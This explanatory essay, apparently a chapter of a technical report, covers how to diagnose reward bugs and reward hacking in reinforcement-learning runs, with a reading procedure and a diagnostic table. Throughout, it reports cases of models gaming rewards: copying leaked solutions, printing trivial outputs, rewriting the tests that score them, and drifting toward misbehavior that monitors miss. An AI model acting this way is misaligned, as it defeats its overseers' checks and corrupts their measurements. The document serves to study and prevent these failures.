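Reading replies would hardly help here, since the likely effect is that the reasoning omits something. But anyone who read the exact text the reward function received would see the reasoning in it. Redwood argues that reading 100 random examples would probably have caught the larger error, if the reader knew the reasoning should be absent. By the sampling formula, 100 examples would miss a fault in 8% of episodes only about 0.02% of the time, but they would miss the error that affected less than 0.01% of episodes at least 99% of the time.

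For the rarer error, Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a stored episode and checking whether the reward changes. A program can run this metamorphic test on many thousands of episodes. Some reward functions score the same episode slightly differently each time, so the test has to look for changes larger than that variation. Redwood estimates that one person should have been able to notice the larger error in a few hours, and that building a process to catch such faults reliably would have taken a couple of weeks. These are guesses from outside Anthropic, and Redwood presents its account of what happened there as speculation.

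### Models as readers

People can't read most of what a large developer's models write. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Reading 141,000 runs at five minutes each would take one person 11,750 hours, or almost six working years. Developers are therefore increasingly having models read the outputs first and people judge the findings.

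*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) measures how well a model finds defects by reading code, using 110 defective Python functions that had passed their visible tests and 150 correct ones. A single reading caught 10.7% of the defective functions. Eight readings caught 30.0%, counting a function as caught if any reading reported a serious defect, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight would have caught about 60%, but the readings tended to miss the same defects. Switching to a stronger model from the same vendor lowered the share caught in eight readings by 26.4 percentage points. These short functions differ from training code, but like training code with an objective bug, they seemed to work.

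These rates help explain why reviewers dismiss real alerts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are defective and a model reads each one eight times with the success rates above. It flags 30 of the defective programs and 144 of the correct ones, so only 17% of its alerts are real. A reviewer who has rejected five false alarms in a row will probably look less carefully at the sixth alert.

Running code can remove many false alarms. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) identified 324 wrong patches that had earned a reward in the training data of SWE-smith, a collection of programming tasks. For most of them, a model wrote probes to expose wrong behavior, two models screened the results, and a stricter model review followed. For 290 of the 324, the researchers then had a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong patch fails. Anyone can run such a test without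 trusting the model that suggested it, and adding it to the task repairs the reward. The other 34 lack a verified repair.

A reader can also compare several outputs for the same task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes model judges that examine groups of attempts. If two nearly identical patches received different grades, at least one grade is probably wrong, and a judge can see this without knowing the correct solution. When no attempt succeeds, a judge investigates whether the task is hard, poorly specified or broken. Passing solutions are examined separately to find gaps in the tests.

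Some searches of model outputs need no judgment. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explains that the official software images for the SWE-Bench benchmark still contained the future commits with the correct solutions, so a model could earn a reward by looking them up. In an experiment with Qwen3-32B, the researchers tracked this behavior by counting commands such as "git log --all" in its transcripts. A keyword count takes little enough compute to run on every transcript and doesn't rely on a judge that might share the trained model's opinions, but it finds only what someone thought to search for.

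OpenAI has tested automated reading on ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues took recent conversations with a released model, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. Models then searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior and graded them for 20 known kinds. The researchers wanted to predict how often each kind would occur after release. In 13 comparable cases where the rate changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12, compared with 7 for testing on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. A later test on GPT-5.1 showed that the search would have exposed the calculator behavior before release. But for GPT-5.4, the method predicted that behavior in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, about one twenty-first of the actual rate, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the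 real one.

Williams and colleagues used the same graders to measure misbehavior before and after release, so a fault that the graders overlook is missing from both measurements, and the prediction still looks accurate. The 12 out of 13 figure is therefore not a detection rate for the graders. A held-out loss has the same problem when it uses the training run's faulty mask.

### When the reader shares the fault

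The graders in that study were GPT-5 models reading the replies of other GPT-5 models. Models from one developer often train on similar data, sometimes on each other's outputs, and may have learned from the same rewards. If a faulty reward taught both the grader and the trained model to treat long lists of disclaimers as a sign of honesty, the grader may approve of them. The goblins could have spread to a grader in the same way, since OpenAI found many examples of them in GPT-5.5's training data.

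A model used to read outputs can also fail to reveal a mistake in its instructions. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) tested this with published grading schemes whose categories had gaps, where no category fits, or overlaps, where several do. The model could answer "none" or "several". Qwen3.8-Flash-Next got every control question right, but on most of the defective items it returned a single category, even when told to apply the text exactly as written. If a team asks such a model to grade replies against a contradictory reward description, the grades may all look sensible and give no hint of the contradiction.

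A reader model from another developer is less likely to share the trained model's habits, but some risk remains because different developers' models learn from much of the same public text. A team can measure that risk directly by inserting known faults into a sample, such as reversed preference pairs, missing end tokens and unwarranted disclaimers, and counting how many the reader reports. This gives a detection rate for those faults on the team's own data, which is more relevant than a published figure, but it doesn't show how well the reader detects faults that nobody has imagined. After the July incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing before release had not warned of misalignment as severe as what occurred.

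### A reading procedure

The evidence suggests a routine that a small team can follow during a run:

1. Before training starts, write a few sentences describing a good reply and one that should score badly. Choose 50 prompts that cover every task and personality, and keep them fixed.
2. At each checkpoint, generate replies to the fixed prompts with the same settings. Reading them next to the previous checkpoint's replies makes a change in style or length easy to spot.
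3. Add 50 replies drawn at random from the latest training data. The fixed prompts would miss the same kinds of fault every time.
4. Add ten pairs of replies, each with one of the highest-reward replies and one of the lowest for the same prompt. Hide the scores and ask which reply is better.
5. Print the raw text with its special tokens and length. For some replies, also print the exact input that the reward function received.
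6. Give everything to a reader who hasn't seen the loss, the reward or the benchmark scores. Someone who knows that the reward has risen may interpret strange replies charitably.
7. Ask for counts and examples as well as an overall impression, and let the reader pause the run.

The pairs in step 4 can reveal an inverted reward with little reading. Suppose the reader agrees with a correct reward on 80% of such pairs. If the reward is correct, the reader prefers the high-reward reply in five or fewer of the ten pairs only 3% of the time. If its sign is inverted, the reader prefers the high-reward reply in six or more pairs only 0.6% of the time. Twenty replies are therefore enough to detect an inverted sign that the reward curve would hide. The test doesn't work if every reply in a group is equally bad, as the GPT-2 model's eventually were, so it belongs early in the run.

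Reading 50 random replies at each of six checkpoints gives 300 replies, enough for a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of replies if it was present from the beginning. If the fault appears only at the last checkpoint, just 50 of those replies can reveal it, and the chance of missing it rises to 61%. Model readers and keyword counts can cover the remaining outputs, with people checking a random sample of both the alerts they dismiss and those they accept.

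*Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own outputs, prints complete transcripts, each with its source experiment and checkpoint, its length, and the grader's verdict. A team that saves transcripts with these details can later search them for the first appearance of a strange behavior and decide which checkpoint to return to.

At one minute each, reading the 120 replies takes two hours per checkpoint. Transcripts of agents that work for hours take far longer to read, so a team may have to read fewer of them and use a program to search the rest for specific commands or phrases.

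## Telling a bug from a model exploiting its reward

A reader may find an agent behaving oddly in a run whose logged reward keeps rising. The behavior alone doesn't show what went wrong, because four different faults can produce it:

- An objective bug: the reward code departs from the written definition of the reward.
- A flawed definition: the code follows the definition, but the definition departs from what the designers want.
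- A faulty environment or grader: the agent earns reward through a defect in the program it acts in, or in the program that scores it.
- A wrong goal: the reward is right, but the agent learned a different goal that earned the same reward during training.

Researchers usually count it as reward hacking when a model exploits a flawed reward definition or a faulty environment. If the model learns a wrong goal, they call that goal misgeneralization.

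### A documented case of each

OpenAI's GPT-2 run with the flipped reward sign had a bug in its objective, since the reward was defined to favor text that people would rate highly. A more recent bug of this kind exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward code. A comment under Redwood Research's post quotes a statement, apparently Anthropic's, that the error affected only three kinds of task: operating a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and math environments. A team that inspected only programming tasks would have missed the error.

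OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of a flawed reward definition. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

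DeepMind (2020) explains the points as a shaping reward, which pays the agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. Such a reward can change which behavior earns the most, unless it is potential-based. A potential-based reward pays only for the change in some measure of progress, Φ. Ignoring the discount that many methods apply to later rewards, a boat that moves from state s to state s′ earns

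Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

These changes add up to zero around a closed loop, so circling earns nothing. But under the game's own rule, every lap of the lagoon earns the reward for three more targets.

Language models have exploited flawed reward definitions too. *Agnostics* (2025) reports an experiment that trained Qwen 3 4B models to solve problems in the programming language Lua. A program earned 1 if it passed all tests and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The models often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing only "0". They ended up worse at Lua than a sister model trained on Fortran.

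Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a faulty environment in *Maco-RL*. They trained Qwen models on tasks that included adding features to existing software. Copies of the finished code remained on the agents' machines, and the agents learned to find them. In one early run, they did so in 12.33% of all attempts at these tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Therefore, at most about 29% of attempts earned a reward, and at most about 16% earned one without copying. The tests still measured what the researchers wanted, but the agents could find the answers in the environment.

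The standard example of a wrong goal is a game in which the agent has to collect a coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coin was always at the right end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The two goals earn the same reward until someone moves the coin, and then the agent still runs right and earns nothing.

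Reward hacking earns a high reward, which distinguishes it from a wrong goal. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), goal misgeneralization concerns deployed agents whose goals conflict with the training objective. The odd episodes therefore tend to come from new situations, where the reward is low, while the reward in the training log keeps rising.

### The tests in order

Four tests narrow down the cause. The order below starts with the one that needs the least computing:

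| Test | Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the reward of the odd episodes from the written definition | Differs from the log | Objective bug |
| | Matches, and is high | Flawed definition or faulty environment |
| | Matches, and is low | Wrong goal, or a model that hasn't learned the task |
| Score a scripted good policy and a random one | Both score about the same | The reward ignores the behavior, perhaps because an input is missing |
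| | The random one scores higher | Inverted sign |
| | The odd agent beats the good policy | Flawed definition or faulty environment |
| Plot the reward against a separate measure of the intended outcome | They move in opposite directions | Anything except a wrong goal |
| | They rise together | The odd behavior may be a good strategy |
| Repair the code, leave the definition alone and retrain briefly | The behavior disappears | Objective bug |
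| | The behavior returns | Flawed definition, faulty environment or incomplete repair |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A scripted good policy can be a reference solution, a simple program that does the task properly, or a recording of a person doing it.

### Recomputing the reward by hand

Someone who didn't write the reward code takes ten or twenty unusual episodes and calculates each reward term by hand from its written definition. They start from the raw reply or the final state of the environment, because a stored test result may already contain the mistake. A rule-based reward has no random variation, so a single mismatch shows that the code and the definition disagree. A reward model has no definition to calculate from, but the team can still check the text it received and the sign and weight of its score.

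Suppose a team uses the Lua reward from *Agnostics* and finds that its model now prints "0" for almost every problem. The following table compares 100 programs from early in the run with 100 from late in the run. It also gives the rewards from a hypothetical faulty program, which treats every program that finishes without an error as having passed the tests:

| Outcome | Early programs | Late programs | Reward by the definition | Reward from the faulty code |
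|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Finishes with a wrong answer | 55 | 93 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Crashes | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The average reward rises from 0.16 to 0.21 with correct code and from 0.60 to 0.95 with the faulty code. Because both curves rise and the replies are identical, the team can't use the slope of the curve or the replies to tell which program it is running.

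A program that only prints "0" should earn 0.2 under the reward definition. If the log shows 0.2 for each of ten such programs, the code is correct and the definition is flawed. If the log shows 1, the code has a bug.

Fixing the bug may not end the behavior, because the definition can be flawed as well. Let p be the chance that a real attempt solves the problem and c the chance that it crashes. A real attempt then earns on average

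p + 0.2(1 − p − c)

Printing "0" always earns 0.2, which is more than real attempts earn on average whenever c is greater than 4p. The early programs had p = 5% and c = 40%, so real attempts averaged 0.16 and the model earned more by printing "0". If only 10% of attempts had crashed, real attempts would have averaged 0.22, and the same reward definition would have favored them.

### Scripted policies

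The boat race is an example of comparison with a good policy. Human players who tried to win scored less than an agent that circled without finishing, so the score rewarded circling more than racing.

The Lua reward passes the test because it ranks outputs correctly: a reference solution earns 1, a program that prints "0" earns 0.2, and random text crashes and earns 0. The model still learned to print "0", because it could do that reliably and could rarely solve the problem. The team therefore also needs to know what the model earns when it makes a real attempt.

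A scripted policy can also separate a faulty environment from a flawed reward. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) describes faults that researchers deliberately inserted into a simulated data center whose cooling an agent controls. One makes a temperature sensor read 5°C too high. Another is a reward-hacking pattern in which the agent keeps switching its settings back and forth, which lowers energy use at each instant but breaks the temperature limits over several steps. Both lead to badly controlled temperatures. A simple scripted policy that follows the sensor would also control the temperature badly with the faulty sensor, because it acts on the same false readings. With the flawed reward, it would keep the temperature within limits and earn less reward than the agent.

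The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce behavior that should be physically impossible. If it can, the simulator has a bug.

### Reward against intended outcome

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proves that if the agent may follow any policy, including random ones, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. A designer therefore can't rule out hacking in advance by choosing a reward close to the intended one, so someone has to measure the intended outcome during the run.

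The measure must not share code with the reward. In the Lua example, the average reward rises from 0.16 to 0.21 while the share of solved problems falls from 5% to 2%. *R²PO* (2026) reports a real case in which the training reward required only that a reply contain the markers around its reasoning and answer, but the evaluation accepted each marker only once. The model learned to write extra blocks of reasoning, and its rate of format errors rose from 0.125% to 46.625% during training.

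An inverted sign also makes the reward and the outcome diverge, as the earlier derivation shows, so this test can't replace recomputing the reward. But it can show that an agent's strange behavior is legitimate. The 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised players so much that they thought the operator might have made a mistake, as David Silver of DeepMind recalls in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The move helped AlphaGo win, which was what its designers wanted.

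### Repairing the code and retraining

The retraining should start from a checkpoint saved before the odd behavior appeared, and a second run from the same checkpoint should keep the old code. Otherwise the team can't tell whether the repair or the extra training changed the behavior.

Retraining should last well beyond the step at which the behavior first appeared, because the behavior can fade and later return. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that trained on the same coding problems with and without permission to change the tests that scored them. With permission, the models tried to rewrite the tests during roughly the first ten steps, mostly failed, and then turned to solving the problems. From about step 25 they began rewriting the tests again, this time successfully. A team that looked only at steps 10 to 20 would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

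A third run with random rewards helps show whether the reward matters. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, reinforcement learning cut the share of answers that skipped the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while the share stayed flat in a control run with random rewards. If the odd behavior also develops under random rewards, the cause is something other than the reward, such as the training loop or data the model saw earlier.

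Before retraining, the team should run the old exploit and a correct solution against the repaired code to confirm that the exploit now fails and the correct solution still passes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* had a language model judge whether new tests blocked known exploits. When the researchers ran those tests on the reference solutions and the exploits, 30 of the 61 positive verdicts they could check were wrong. The judge marked seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

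### Cases that fit more than one cause

A defective grader that an agent exploits can be an objective bug, a flawed definition or a faulty environment, depending on what the team wrote down. The coding environments in *SimHack* (2026) have deliberate loopholes of this kind. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the real tests or a weaker check that doesn't require solving the problem, so an exploit earns the same 3.5 points as a correct solution.

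If the written definition awards the 3 points for solving the problem, recomputing the reward by hand gives 0.5, which doesn't match the log, so the weaker check is an objective bug. If the definition awards them whenever the check reports success, the hand calculation gives 3.5 and the definition is flawed. The code and the agent are the same in both cases. The team has to fix the check either way, so it can do that before deciding which label applies.

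A requirement can also be missing because nobody decided whether to have one. According to Redwood, the reward process for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, also had access to the model's reasoning, but Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided by then whether to avoid this. The later exposures were bugs because they broke a stated rule, while the Opus 4 exposure may have had the same effect on the model without being a bug.

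*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) mentions two common weaknesses of automatic graders: programs that check math answers can misread them, and unit tests cover only part of what a program should do. Misreading an answer is a coding mistake, but incomplete tests are closer to a flawed definition of correctness, since no test suite checks everything.

Sometimes unintended behavior depends on several conditions at once. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems. In one, an agent playing Pokémon Red earned a reward whenever the screen looked new. It stopped exploring and stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. This happened because the reward was for novelty, the scenery moved at random, and the agent saw raw pixels. Changing any one of these would have stopped the behavior. The developer raised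 the reward's threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

The same collection separates agents that exploit a loose reward from agents that exploit weaknesses in the environment to pursue a sound one, but it describes one case as possibly belonging to either group. In that case, two teams of agents were playing hide-and-seek on a field without edges, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers added walls around the field and a penalty for leaving it.

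A team that changes several things at once may never learn what caused a problem. In the *Maco-RL* project, a language model that graded office tasks was too lenient about invalid tool calls, and the reward in these tasks collapsed repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues made the checks stricter, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt that contained a malformed call, giving it zero reward. Training was then stable from step 170 to step 270, but the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

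### Why the label matters

Each cause calls for a different remedy:

- For an objective bug, the team fixes the code and keeps the definition. It may also have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.
- For a flawed definition, reviewing the code is wasted effort. The team has to redesign the reward and then test the new one from the beginning.
- For a faulty environment or grader, the reward can stay as it is while the team removes the defect. The developers of the Beam model, for example, cleaned leaked solutions out of their environments. They also scored each submitted patch in a separate environment, so that an agent couldn't carry changes from its own workspace into the grader. This is described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.
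- For a wrong goal, neither the code nor the reward needs to change. The training tasks have to include cases in which the two goals differ, such as levels with the coin on the left, and the model has to train on them.

Misdiagnosing a failure can make it worse. If the designers of the coin game had blamed the reward and added a penalty for running right, they would have punished the agent on the levels where running right leads to the coin. Counts that mix causes are also hard to act on. For instance, the share of environments that Anthropic flagged in its review combines exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong configurations.

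### Whether the behavior persists after a repair

Removing the reward for an exploit doesn't necessarily remove the exploit, because GRPO and similar methods learn nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Suppose each task gets eight attempts, as in *Maco-RL*, an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and the exploit earns nothing after the repair. If half the attempts still use the exploit, each attempt has a 10% chance of earning a reward, so 57% of the groups contain at least one success to learn from, and the rest score zero on every attempt. If 99% of the attempts use it, only 1.6% of the groups contain a success. An exploit should therefore be much easier to train away early than late, which is another reason to return to an earlier checkpoint.

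Few measurements exist so far, and they don't all agree. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models were trained with a prompt that told them about a loophole, and they exploited it almost every time. When the researchers removed that sentence from the prompt, the behavior nearly vanished. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the behavior depended on the prompt and had not become a deep habit. The behavior may be harder to stop in a model that discovers a loophole by itself, because there is no such sentence to remove.

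Exploits can also return in a new form after a fix. After the hide-and-seek researchers closed off the field, the agents found several flaws in the physics simulator. Seekers learned to ride on top of a box to get over the hiders' walls, and hiders learned to push ramps out of the playing area. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that look for loopholes in simulated rule systems, such as drug patents and credit-card terms, while new rules close the loopholes they find. When the researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of these systems, loopholes kept accumulating to the end. In some systems the models kept the old mechanism and adapted it to the wording of the new rules, many of which had targeted the visible reward term but not the mechanism.

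Punishing only the exploits that a monitor detects has a similar weakness. Redwood warns that this may just push a model toward misbehavior that is harder to detect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests a training method meant to remove exploits even when the monitor misses some. In one of its six toy environments, the trained model still exploited the reward about 60% of the time after the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable cases.

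Some developers therefore search for exploits before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments. The developers turned these cases into training examples for a stage before reinforcement learning, and report that this improved the model's behavior. They also had a separate agent attack the environments after the usual cleanup. It found many exploits that had never appeared in training, and the developers repeated the search and repair until it found no more. This doesn't prove that the environments are free of defects, since the model in training may find an exploit that the agent missed.
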